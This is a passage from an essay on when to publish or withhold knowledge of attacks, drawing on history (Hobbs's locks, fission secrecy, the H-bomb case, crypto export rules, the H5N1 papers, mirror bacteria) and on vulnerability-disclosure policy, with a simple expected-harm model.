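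Recognising an attack falls somewhere in between. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) discusses Grover, an AI model that a University of Washington team built to write fake news, partly so that others could learn to detect it. When the team removed the articles its detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the team trained the detector on many of them. Defenders in this position need a supply of recent attacks, which a warning that fake articles exist won't provide. But attackers can also use a public detector to discard the articles it catches before they publish, which is a reason to restrict the detector as well.

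Testing a fix usually takes someone who can carry out the attack. Kerckhoffs recounts in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) that an encrypted dispatch reached the French war ministry one Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister didn't know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try reading the message without it, and the officer succeeded within hours. The ministry had been relying on a cipher that a competent enemy could have read the same day, and it found out only because it had a codebreaker on its own staff.

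Some defenders need the whole method, as Hugging Face's staff did when they investigated the break-in. The argument that withholding a method also withholds the defence is therefore strong for people who design defences, test them or investigate attacks, and fairly weak for everyone else. Since the first group is much smaller, it may be possible to give them the method without publishing it.

### The lock dispute and Kerckhoffs's principle

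The idea that publishing attacks improves security is much older than computers. At the Great Exhibition of 1851 in London, the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs became famous for picking two British locks that the public had thought unpickable. According to *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015), Hobbs opened a Chubb lock within thirty minutes. He then took 51 hours, spread over 16 days, to pick a lock by Bramah, a firm that had long offered 200 guineas to anyone who could do so. He put pressure on the bolt and moved the parts inside one by one until each lined up. The Times worried that a taste for lock-picking would spread among people who ought not to be good at it, and some journalists left the method out of their reports.

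Hobbs and Dodd replied that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and knew more about it than honest people could teach them, whereas the owners didn't know their locks were weak. They also argued that open discussion would encourage inventors to make better locks. People who favour publishing software vulnerabilities still use both arguments.

The aftermath doesn't fit either side very well. The safe-maker George Price made numerous enquiries and found no case of a thief picking a good modern lock, which suggests that criminals did not already know Hobbs's method. Yet the method was not a secret. Price says in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained it nearly twenty years earlier, though fortunately very few people knew. He complained that Hobbs had now taught it to every lock-picker in England who had the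 tools and the dexterity to use it.

That fear also proved exaggerated. Churchill reports that a decade later, Price examined 36 recent safe-breakings and found that thieves had picked the lock in only two. Burglars had easier methods. The thieves who stole bullion from the South-Eastern Railway in 1855 copied the keys, and a gang that robbed a London jeweller in 1865 hammered metal wedges into the safe and wrenched the door open.

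Lockmakers responded as Hobbs and Dodd had hoped. They added guards that stopped anyone putting several tools into the keyhole, and false notches to frustrate the new technique. However, Churchill argues that the contests made firms concentrate on locks and neglect the design of safes. Publishing the method of attack apparently did little harm, but it led firms to spend some of their effort on a problem they didn't really have.

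Kerckhoffs gave the idea its best-known form thirty years later, in a list of six requirements for a military cipher. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By secrecy he meant hiding the tables, codebooks or machines, and the key still had to be secret.

Kerckhoffs's reasons were mostly practical. If an army gives secret codebooks to many officers, it may lose one in any battle, so it can trust only its commanders-in-chief with them. A key is easier to protect, because officers can memorise it and change it. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, point out that people who cite the principle often forget this part. He also wanted military schools to teach ciphers openly and officers to learn codebreaking, because otherwise they would make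 blunders that give away the key of even the best cipher. This is an early version of the first two steps of the argument.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers shouldn't rely on keeping a design secret, but they don't have to publish it, as Schneier (2002) explains in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*. Schneier thinks publication helps in cryptography because many capable people are willing to examine a design, and because others on the same side are building similar systems and can learn from it. He would keep a missile guidance algorithm classified because few friendly people could use it, while potential enemies could.

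Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, cite Kerckhoffs in arguing that discouraging or outlawing discussion of weaknesses is extremely dangerous for the security of computers and networks. They may well be right about computers, but their conclusion doesn't follow from Kerckhoffs's principle alone, which concerns systems that someone designs and can redesign. A cipher's designer can put all the secrecy into a key, which users can replace after a leak, but people can't replace their immune systems after someone publishes a way to defeat them.

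The legal scholar Peter Swire gives another reason why secrecy works worse for computers than for armies. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, which summarises his 2004 article, secrecy is most effective against a first attack. Hackers can probe a firewall or a copy of a program repeatedly with little effort and learn its secrets from their failures, but an army usually can't attack the same base thousands of times to learn how it is defended. Swire also argues that disclosure mostly informs the enemy in military settings, because a general knows who the defenders are and can order them to adopt a better defence. The makers of widely used software often can't inform only the friendly users or force them to act, so disclosure helps the defenders more.

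### When publishing favours defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe develop these points into a framework for judging whether publishing a piece of research would help people misuse it more than it would help others prevent the misuse. The first factor is what attackers would know without publication. The more likely they are to discover a result themselves or get it from each other, the less harm publication adds.

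However, they think researchers should ignore the chance that another group will soon publish the same thing, and should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice for a journal or a funder, whose policy affects many papers. It is less convincing for a single scientist who knows that rivals won't follow the rule, since the rivals' papers will cause the harm anyway.

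People who argue that attackers will get a capability anyway rarely ask whether defenders would too. If defenders would have found the result without publication, publishing it helps them little. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of misuse on a platform such as Facebook, where the main defender employs many AI researchers and is probably more likely than the attackers to make the discovery independently. A warning can also be redundant if there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology and defenders already know about it.

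The effect of publication also depends on how well each side can use what it learns. Attackers have to notice the research, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out. Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the result but not to discover it. Working exploit code extends this zone to people with almost no skill, whereas a theoretical insight helps only those who could nearly have reached it themselves.

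This is a problem for some versions of step 4. Defenders of publication often point out that a hostile government could do the research itself, but there may be thousands of less capable attackers who could use the published research and could not do it themselves. In 2019 two master's students at Brown University rebuilt a version of GPT-2 to show that OpenAI's staged release was futile. They showed that a capable outsider could replicate the model, but most people who wanted to produce fake reviews in 2019 could not have trained a large language model.

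Knowledge about attacks also differs in how easily people can turn it into a defence. Someone who knows exactly how a software exploit works is close to knowing which line of code to change, but a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. On this view, publishing nuclear engineering research in the 1960s would have made countries such as India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities without giving either a better defence.

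Publication can help defenders by bringing more people to work on a solution, but only if a solution exists. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and the patch removes it completely. There is still no vaccine against HIV, despite decades of published research. Airports have no cheap way to stop drones, which can approach many targets from many directions.

A solution only helps once it reaches the people who need it. A company can fix its own website at once, and much downloaded software updates itself, but physical systems are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out the master key of a large building from one ordinary key, and wrote that there was no simple or completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Owners would have had to replace their locks building by building and lose the convenience of a master key. Locksmiths accused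 the researcher, who came from computer security, of being irresponsible. The disagreement is easier to understand given that fixes usually spread much faster in software than in locks.

Shevlane and Dafoe mainly worry that AI researchers have borrowed ideas about publication from computer security, where conditions favour openness. The creators of Grover, for example, argued that malicious people could easily build their own model and that knowing about an attack helps people prepare for it. These claims are often true of software flaws. But AI imitates human activity, so people who misuse it often exploit social habits, which nobody can patch.

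In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The trick worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit so useful that few would give it up. Software that detects fake voices might help, but using it widely could mean monitoring phone calls, and it would sometimes flag real voices. Warning the public about fake text could also make people distrust true reports. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does.

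In 2020, the main concerns about AI misuse were fake text and fake voices. Some AI models are now very good at finding flaws in software, which ordinary patches can fix. How well the lessons of software security apply therefore depends more on what an attack exploits than on whether the researchers work in AI. They apply fairly well to a model that finds bugs and badly to one that imitates voices.

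Even so, releasing a model that finds bugs, unlike publishing a single bug, may expose thousands of flaws at once, and developers have to keep up with patching them. The vendors in Mosk's study did keep up, but they include some of the richest software companies in the world, and a volunteer who maintains a small program alone might not be able to.

### A simple model

A simple calculation shows how these factors combine. Let H be the harm that attackers would do if they had the knowledge and nobody had a fix. Let p be the probability that attackers get the knowledge even if defenders withhold it. Let e be the share of harm that the fix prevents for people who have it, and let u be the share of potential victims who get the fix in time.

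Suppose first that withholding the knowledge means nobody develops a fix. The expected harm is then pH. If researchers publish, attackers certainly have the knowledge, but the fix prevents a fraction eu of the harm, leaving (1 − eu)H. Publishing is better when (1 − eu)H is less than pH, which is the same as

p + eu > 1.

The numbers in these two examples are invented, but they illustrate how software and biology can give opposite answers.

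| | p | e | u | p + eu | Harm if withheld | Harm if published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.16 | 0.40H | 0.24H |
| Pathogen | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10H | 0.70H |

In the software case, publishing reduces expected harm by 40%, even though attackers had a less than even chance of finding the flaw otherwise. In the pathogen case, publishing multiplies expected harm by seven. If attackers are certain to get the knowledge anyway (p = 1), publishing is better whenever it leads to a fix that helps at all. People who make the five-step argument often seem to have this case in mind. If there is no fix, publishing is never better, whatever p is.

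The result for software depends heavily on how many people install the patch. If u falls below about 0.63, withholding is the better choice even though the patch works just as well. This may happen with medical devices or factory equipment that owners rarely update. In the pathogen case, publishing would do less harm than withholding only if the probability that attackers find the method anyway exceeded 0.7.

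A weakness can often be fixed without making the attack public. IBM's team built a defence into DES without publishing the attack, and someone who finds a software flaw can tell its maker privately. If the maker in the software example quietly issues an equally good patch that reaches only half the users, the expected harm from withholding is 0.4 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.5)H, or 0.21H, slightly less than the 0.24H from publishing. The need to inform defenders therefore doesn't always justify publication.

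The model also assumes that attackers do the same harm however they get the knowledge, but publication usually gives it to many more of them. If the few who would discover the flaw independently could do only half as much harm, the expected harm from withholding falls to 0.20H and publishing is again worse. However, attackers may ignore what researchers publish, as burglars mostly ignored Hobbs's technique. In the pathogen example, publishing would do less harm only if the chance of attackers using the published method were below about 0.14, which is only slightly above their 0.1 chance of getting it without publication.

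The model hardly accounts for time. The longer a flaw stays secret, the more likely attackers are to find it, at a rate that depends on how often people rediscover flaws, while a patch may be ready in a month. The choice is then when to publish, which a single value of p can't describe. The model also ignores future defences, such as the ciphers that NTT might have designed better, and the scientific and economic benefits of research, which Shevlane and Dafoe also leave out of their framework. It counts only expected harm, so it gives a one in a thousand chance of a billion deaths the same weight as a million certain deaths. Someone who gives extra weight to catastrophes on that scale would withhold more than someone following the formula.

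All three quantities are guesses in most real cases. When p + eu is close to 1, a small error in any of them changes the answer, so the formula is little help. The pathogen example is less sensitive to such errors. Even if p were 0.5, five times the estimate, withholding would still do less harm than publishing.

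## What happened when dangerous findings were held back in the past?

The model above depends heavily on p, the probability that attackers get the knowledge even if defenders withhold it. Nobody can measure p in advance, but past attempts at secrecy give some idea of how long secrets last and what harm keeping them does. American physicists kept important findings about nuclear fission out of print throughout the Second World War, but in 1979 a court order delayed publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb by only a few months.

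### The fission papers

Bostrom's story about Leo Szilard has some basis in fact. Szilard did try to persuade other physicists to keep quiet, and in 1935 he proposed sharing dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists found the idea of scientific secrecy alien and thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which it was for the mechanisms he then had in mind.

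The discovery of uranium fission in December 1938 made the proposal urgent. A chain reaction is possible only if each atom that splits releases enough neutrons to split others. In early 1939 only two groups were testing whether uranium did this, one at Columbia University in New York, where Szilard and Enrico Fermi worked, and one under Frédéric Joliot in Paris. Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!", but he agreed to follow the majority, and the Columbia group asked the *Physical Review* to delay its papers. Szilard's friends also gained the support of Niels Bohr, a laboratory in Washington and several leading British physicists.

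Joliot refused because he believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that only two refugees seemed to be promoting. His group also feared losing credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. A mistaken American press release, which implied that a Washington laboratory had already announced the French result, also made secrecy look pointless. Joliot's refusal ended the scheme, and the Columbia group then published too. In April the French estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), and their paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

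A second attempt in June 1940 worked much better. Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist who chaired a National Research Council subcommittee, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before publishing them. His subcommittee cleared harmless papers for publication and restricted the others to a limited number of researchers. Breit had no legal power, and the government had left the matter to the scientists. But the collapse of France was changing many minds, and nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal. Breit also expected to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates, so authors would still get credit. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official history of the bomb project, describes the arrangement as "very successful in preventing publication".

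One of the withheld results may have mattered a great deal. The kind of reactor physicists were planning needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon would work. German scientists wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and switched to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never managed to get enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. His caution seems right, since Germany never put anything like America's resources into a bomb. The secrecy also hurt an ally, because the British went on regarding carbon as an unlikely choice.

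Self-censorship also fails when authors don't recognise that their result is dangerous. In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published the first step towards making plutonium because they hadn't seen its connection with fission. A few weeks earlier, Szilard had persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting the whole process. Turner hadn't realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb.

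### What the silence revealed

The secrecy may also have alerted the Soviet Union. The physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics, correctly inferred that there was a secret project, and wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) says Stalin promptly set up a bomb programme in response. But a review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb says it is unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference, since Soviet intelligence had also obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible.

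The physicists did little to hide that they were withholding research. TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of all scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice. Someone who already understood fission could infer from this that a project existed, but not that carbon worked as a moderator. So a gap in the literature can reveal that a secret exists without revealing its technical content.

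Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted their two papers on the discovery of plutonium in January and March 1941, but neither appeared until April 1946. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reproduces the letters in which the editor, John Tate, asked whether he could print 18 withheld papers and letters. Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, replied that more delay would do "actual harm" to research, but wanted Tate to check with others because of the current "spy scare hysteria". Eight months earlier, the government had itself published an account that discussed plutonium. Nobody had set a date for ending the secrecy, so it continued after most of the reason for it had gone. Seaborg and McMillan still won a Nobel Prize, but a delay like this would probably be worse for someone at the start of a career. Szilard had suggested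 extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing.

### Born secret and the hydrogen bomb

After the war, the US replaced this voluntary system with a law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it until the government declassifies it. This "born secret" doctrine covers private citizens who have never seen a classified document.

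Secrecy about nuclear weapons proved hard to enforce. *H-bomb headaches* (Wellerstein, 2015) explains that officials mostly declined to comment when outsiders speculated about weapons, because telling someone that they had hit on a secret would confirm it. They were stricter with insiders. In 1950 they cut several passages from an article by Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, though *Scientific American* had printed much the same information a month earlier. One passage was about which form of hydrogen fuel a bomb would need. Readers would have taken this as a guess if an outsider had written it, but coming from Bethe it would have suggested that the government's scientists had found no easier way.

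In 1979 the US government asked a federal court to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had put the article together from unclassified sources. Warren (1979) granted the order in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. The judge doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists, but thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive approaches. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

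Warren's main argument was the "disparity of risk" between two mistakes. If he wrongly stopped the article, a later court could correct the mistake, but if he wrongly allowed it, the result could be nuclear war. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it assumes that the order would keep the information secret, which it did not. Physicists at Argonne, a government laboratory, wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, the Department of Energy classified their letter and seven newspapers printed it. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reports that the *Madison Press Connection* published another classified letter on the subject in September, and that the government dropped the case the next day. Morland's article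 came out in November. Wellerstein says it became the standard depiction of how the bomb works, partly because the government's interest seemed to confirm it. No higher court ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional.

It is harder to say whether the original secret did any good. American physicists found the central idea in the spring of 1951. Soviet physicists found their own version in early 1954, according to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*. The spy Klaus Fuchs had passed them early American designs, but these didn't lead them to a workable weapon. So the secret lasted about three years against a well-funded rival with excellent physicists.

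By 1979 only five countries had a hydrogen bomb, which Warren took as evidence that the information was hard to get. The scarcity of materials and factories would explain this equally well. Several groups have worked out a lot about ordinary fission bombs from published sources. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes seminars in which young Pennsylvania physicists, none of them experts on the topics, used the prewar literature to cover subjects such as reactors and the detonation of atomic bombs. In the 1960s a US weapons laboratory asked a few recent physics graduates with no weapons experience to design a fission bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in under three years, though they had no plutonium.

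### Cryptography

When the US government tried to limit the spread of cryptography, it had no scarce material to control, because using a cipher requires only a computer. Until the 1970s, its National Security Agency (NSA) had little competition from universities. Then in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. The following year an NSA employee, J. A. Meyer, warned a professional society of engineers that publishing such work might violate arms export rules. Hellman presented his students' papers at a conference himself, because a court case would have been more dangerous for them than for a tenured professor.

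The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, considered asking for a new law but concluded that this was politically unrealistic. He settled for a voluntary system in which researchers sent papers to the agency before publishing them. The system lasted about a decade, then broke down as businesses found uses for encryption and the field grew. Cryptography in the 1980s lacked the conditions that Breit's committee had depended on, a small profession and a war.

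British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974 and kept it secret until 1997, but academics had rediscovered the main methods by 1977. IBM found the differential attack in 1974, and it stayed out of the open literature until about 1990. These two secrets in the same field lasted very different lengths of time, which suggests that a general estimate of how long rediscovery takes isn't much use for a particular finding.

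The export rules lasted longer and probably did more damage. Into the 1990s, American companies generally needed special permission to sell strong encryption abroad, so they made weaker versions for foreign customers. A typical export product used a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break one by trying keys on spare computers at his institute. The domestic versions used 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

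These rules gave foreign users weaker protection and presumably made some of their messages easier for American intelligence to read. But they did little to stop a determined opponent from getting strong encryption. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP, which provided it, appeared in 1991 and soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

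Some of the weak encryption created for the export rules stayed in use after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker who could interfere with a connection could make a browser and a website use an old export-grade key, even if both supported a strong one. Breaking the 512-bit key took about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of secure websites with trusted certificates accepted such keys. Within a year or so, two more attacks, Logjam and DROWN, exploited other weaknesses left by the export rules.

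This is good evidence that the policy exposed ordinary users, including Americans, to attack. It is weaker evidence of how much they lost, since nobody knows whether criminals had used these flaws. Software makers share the blame because they had left the obsolete options in place for fifteen years. The export rules also differ from keeping a paper secret, because they weakened the products defenders relied on rather than withholding knowledge from them.

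### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. The virus rarely passes between people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Both groups submitted papers to leading journals. The US government, which had funded the research, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should publish the papers.

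In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and details that would let others repeat the work. It thought the harm from misuse could be catastrophic, and that public health officials could learn most of what they needed from the conclusions. The board could only advise, but the journals agreed to wait if the government found a way to give the details to scientists who needed them. The next month, 39 flu researchers announced a pause in this kind of work to allow time for discussion. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

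The board changed its mind at the end of March 2012. It voted unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Members gave several reasons:

- The revised papers were clearer about the risks, and the board no longer thought that they would immediately enable someone to cause harm. Fouchier's virus, for example, was less deadly to ferrets than many people had believed.
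- The findings might help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses.
- Nobody had found a practical way to share the details selectively, partly because of export and freedom of information laws.

Both papers were in print by the end of June. The Dutch government had made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent his revised paper abroad, and he applied under protest.

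The first two reasons concern the danger and benefits of the papers, and accepting them doesn't require doubting that redaction works. The third applies more generally, because a recommendation to tell only the right people is of little use if no institution can identify them and legally send them the information. The board also got involved very late. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011, and many colleagues and reviewers knew about them before the board made its recommendation. The delay of about half a year seems to have done little harm, but there's no evidence that it prevented any. US policy later put more weight on reviewing such experiments before funding them, and from 2014 to 2017 the government paused new funding for some of this research.

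### Asilomar and mirror life

Biologists had already tried stopping experiments before they began. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in mice into a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg didn't carry out the final step. In 1974 a committee of scientists asked for a halt to some such experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules. They matched the precautions to the estimated risk of each type of experiment and ruled out the most dangerous ones.

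The scientists at Asilomar were worried about accidents, and they publicised the danger instead of hiding it. Researchers mostly complied with the pause in their work. A 1978 report found that the danger to the public was of no practical consequence, so the pause may have prevented very little harm. But it was short, and nobody could have been confident in 1974 that the danger was so small.

The warning about mirror bacteria in December 2024 came much earlier in the research. Two of its 38 signatories explain in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that scientists first discussed the danger privately in small meetings. They then published the warning with a 299-page technical report. They feared that infections could spread uncontrollably among people, animals and plants.

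The signatories had good reasons to accept the attention hazard, the risk that their warning could draw anyone who wants a catastrophic weapon to the idea. Nobody can build the organism yet, and the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* cites scientists who think that building it would take a great deal of time and money. The people most likely to build it first were well-meaning researchers, who needed to hear about the danger before they would stop. A public warning would be much harder to defend if a small group could act on it the following week.

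The response so far has mostly consisted of meetings and proposals:

- A fund set up to discuss mirror biology asked for a workshop on the science and its governance, and National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the proceedings.
- The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger action by governments.
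- Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, recommend starting on laws and treaties now because they take so long. They would treat countermeasures only as a limited fallback.

The signatories don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. This is encouraging but weak evidence that researchers will keep heeding the warning, because it is fairly easy to give up something nobody can yet do. BBC Science Focus reports that in March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing, and that further progress could widen the range of people who might attempt it. Voluntary restraint will then be harder to maintain.

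### Why some restrictions lasted longer

Much of the variation in outcomes seems to come from how many people had to agree to withhold a finding, how hard it was to rediscover, and whether anyone could control the materials as well as the ideas.

| Case | Who had to agree | Rediscovery | Materials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1940–46 | A small profession and its editors | Possible for a few states | Scarce | Key results stayed out of print for years |
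| Hydrogen bomb article, 1979 | Every outsider who could work it out | Already under way | Scarce | Stopped for months, then widely published |
| Cryptography, 1977–2000 | Researchers and programmers worldwide | From a few years to about sixteen | Only a computer | Controls collapsed, weak products remained |
| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | Two groups and two journals | Feasible for specialist laboratories | Partly controllable | Published in full after about half a year |
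| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | A small but growing field | Nobody has made one yet | Partly controllable | Restraint so far, not yet tested |

The number of people in a secrecy scheme matters less than whether one of them can defeat it alone. The 1939 pact involved very few laboratories, but Joliot's was one of the two that mattered. More people were involved in the 1940 scheme, but most of their papers had to pass through the same few editors.

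Controlling materials probably matters most when the danger lasts for decades. It also makes secrecy look more effective than it is. Few countries have hydrogen bombs, but the bombs might be nearly as rare if every design had been public since 1951. Cryptography is a better test of secrecy alone, and the government could not contain those ideas for long. Software exploits are similar, because an attacker who has a working exploit needs little else.

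### The secrets nobody hears about

Any list of historical cases is a biased sample because it leaves out the secrets that nobody discovered. As Weart notes, attempts to keep a secret are by nature difficult to observe. If a biologist noticed a dangerous possibility in 1990, told nobody and moved on to another subject, there would be no record of it, even if the decision saved many lives. The cases above therefore probably make secrecy look less effective than it has been.

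But officials can't just assume that there are many hidden successes, because some failures are hidden too. A spy who steals a design has no reason to announce it, and nobody knows which vaccines or ciphers researchers would have developed with findings they never saw. Anyone who knew only that British public-key cryptography had never leaked would have thought the secrecy was working, even after academics published the same methods and it no longer protected anything.

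A fairer test would take everything a group withheld in a given period, whatever happened to it later, and check how soon others found the same results. The 18 papers and letters on Tate's list are a small sample of this kind, but even they come from a war that ended, and the government was then willing to let people read them.

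## When should a discovered weakness be made public?

Computer security comes closest to testing how long a discovered weakness stays secret. Software makers log vulnerability reports with their dates, and sometimes two unconnected people report the same flaw within weeks. These logs give a rough estimate, which matters to anyone who has found a flaw and has to decide whom to tell and when.

### One flaw under three policies

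Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program that runs on a million computers, and anyone who knew about the flaw could take them over. The faulty code is years old, so the users were already in some danger before the researcher found it.

If the researcher tells nobody, no patch appears. All one million computers remain vulnerable to anyone else who finds the flaw, and to anyone who buys or steals it from the researcher. The users can't take precautions because they don't know about the flaw.

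If the researcher immediately publishes everything about the weakness (full disclosure), the software's maker can start working on a patch the same day attackers start working on an attack. Careful users can switch the program off, but everyone else is exposed to every attacker until a patch arrives, which might take 20 days in an emergency.

Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells only the maker at first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the usual deadline for publishing the details as 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. If the maker issues a patch within the 90 days, users are exposed until then only to people who find the flaw independently.

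| Who is exposed, and to whom | Secrecy | Full disclosure | Coordinated disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a patch exists | All users, to anyone who finds, buys or steals the flaw, indefinitely | All users, to every attacker, for 20 days | All users, to independent finders, for 60 days |
| After the patch, before installation | No patch | Slow installers, to every attacker | Slow installers, to anyone who can work out the flaw from the patch |
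| After installation | No patch | Nobody, if the patch works | Nobody, if the patch works |

The middle row is a problem for coordinated disclosure because a patch reveals the flaw even if the maker explains nothing. Anyone can compare the program before and after the update, and the changes usually show where the mistake was. The maker therefore can't protect people who update quickly without helping attackers against people who don't. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that attacks on decoy computers spiked when a maker patched a previously secret flaw, then gradually declined.

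Many people update slowly. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's effect on vulnerability research, cites evidence that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. It also cites a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely, so even people who install every update promptly sometimes stay exposed.

### Why finders set deadlines

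Coordinated disclosure did not always have a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center, which Carnegie Mellon University has run since 1988, used to pass reports to makers and wait for them to act. Many finders complained that makers ignored private reports for months or years. The makers had little reason to hurry, since a fix cost money and the customers who bore the risk didn't know about it. From 1993 some finders published full details on a mailing list called Bugtraq instead, which embarrassed makers into acting but also informed attackers.

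A deadline is a compromise between publishing a flaw immediately and waiting until it is patched. In 2000 CERT began publishing flaws 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not a patch existed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a 90-day limit in 2014. Finders hope never to publish an unpatched flaw, but software makers will take deadlines seriously only if finders sometimes publish flaws that haven't been patched in time.

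There is some evidence that making a flaw public leads software makers to fix it sooner. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined records from CERT and another public database. They found that once a flaw was public, a maker that had not yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. Disclosure wasn't random, so the public flaws may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, an effect this large fits the complaints about makers who ignored private reports.

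In more recent records, makers seem to use most of the time they get to fix a flaw. Lbath and colleagues report that makers fixed 351 of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported between 2019 and 2021. They also sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and gives makers 120 days to fix them. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days. This doesn't prove that makers could have finished much sooner.

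Some makers have responded to reports with legal threats. In July 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of several governments advised makers to promise not to take legal action against researchers acting in good faith. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, the agencies also want makers to acknowledge reports within two to three business days and drop agreements that stop researchers from ever publishing. The rules for reporting flaws in AI models themselves are much less settled.

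### Does finding flaws make software safer?

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla questioned whether well-meaning people should look for flaws at all, which the discussion so far has assumed. When a researcher finds a flaw and the maker patches it, attackers learn about it and target everyone who hasn't updated. If the researcher hadn't looked for the flaw, perhaps nobody would ever have found it.

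The argument can be put as a comparison. Let B be the harm that attackers do once a flaw is public, A the extra harm they do if they find it first and use it in secret, and r the chance that they would ever have found it. Leaving the flaw alone then has an expected cost of r(A + B), while finding and disclosing it costs B. Looking for flaws helps only if

r(A + B) > B.

The first estimates of rediscovery were low. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) describes Andy Ozment's study of Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, in which just under 8% of vulnerabilities had more than one finder. If r is 0.08, secret attacks have to do 11.5 times as much harm as public ones for looking for flaws to be worthwhile. If r is 0.9, they need to do only about a ninth as much. But 0.08 is probably too low, because Ozment's figure covers only the period before a patch came out, and r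 should cover the program's whole life.

Looking for flaws could also help by leaving fewer to be found. But Rescorla examined public records and couldn't rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at the same rate for years, as one would expect if the supply of flaws were practically endless.

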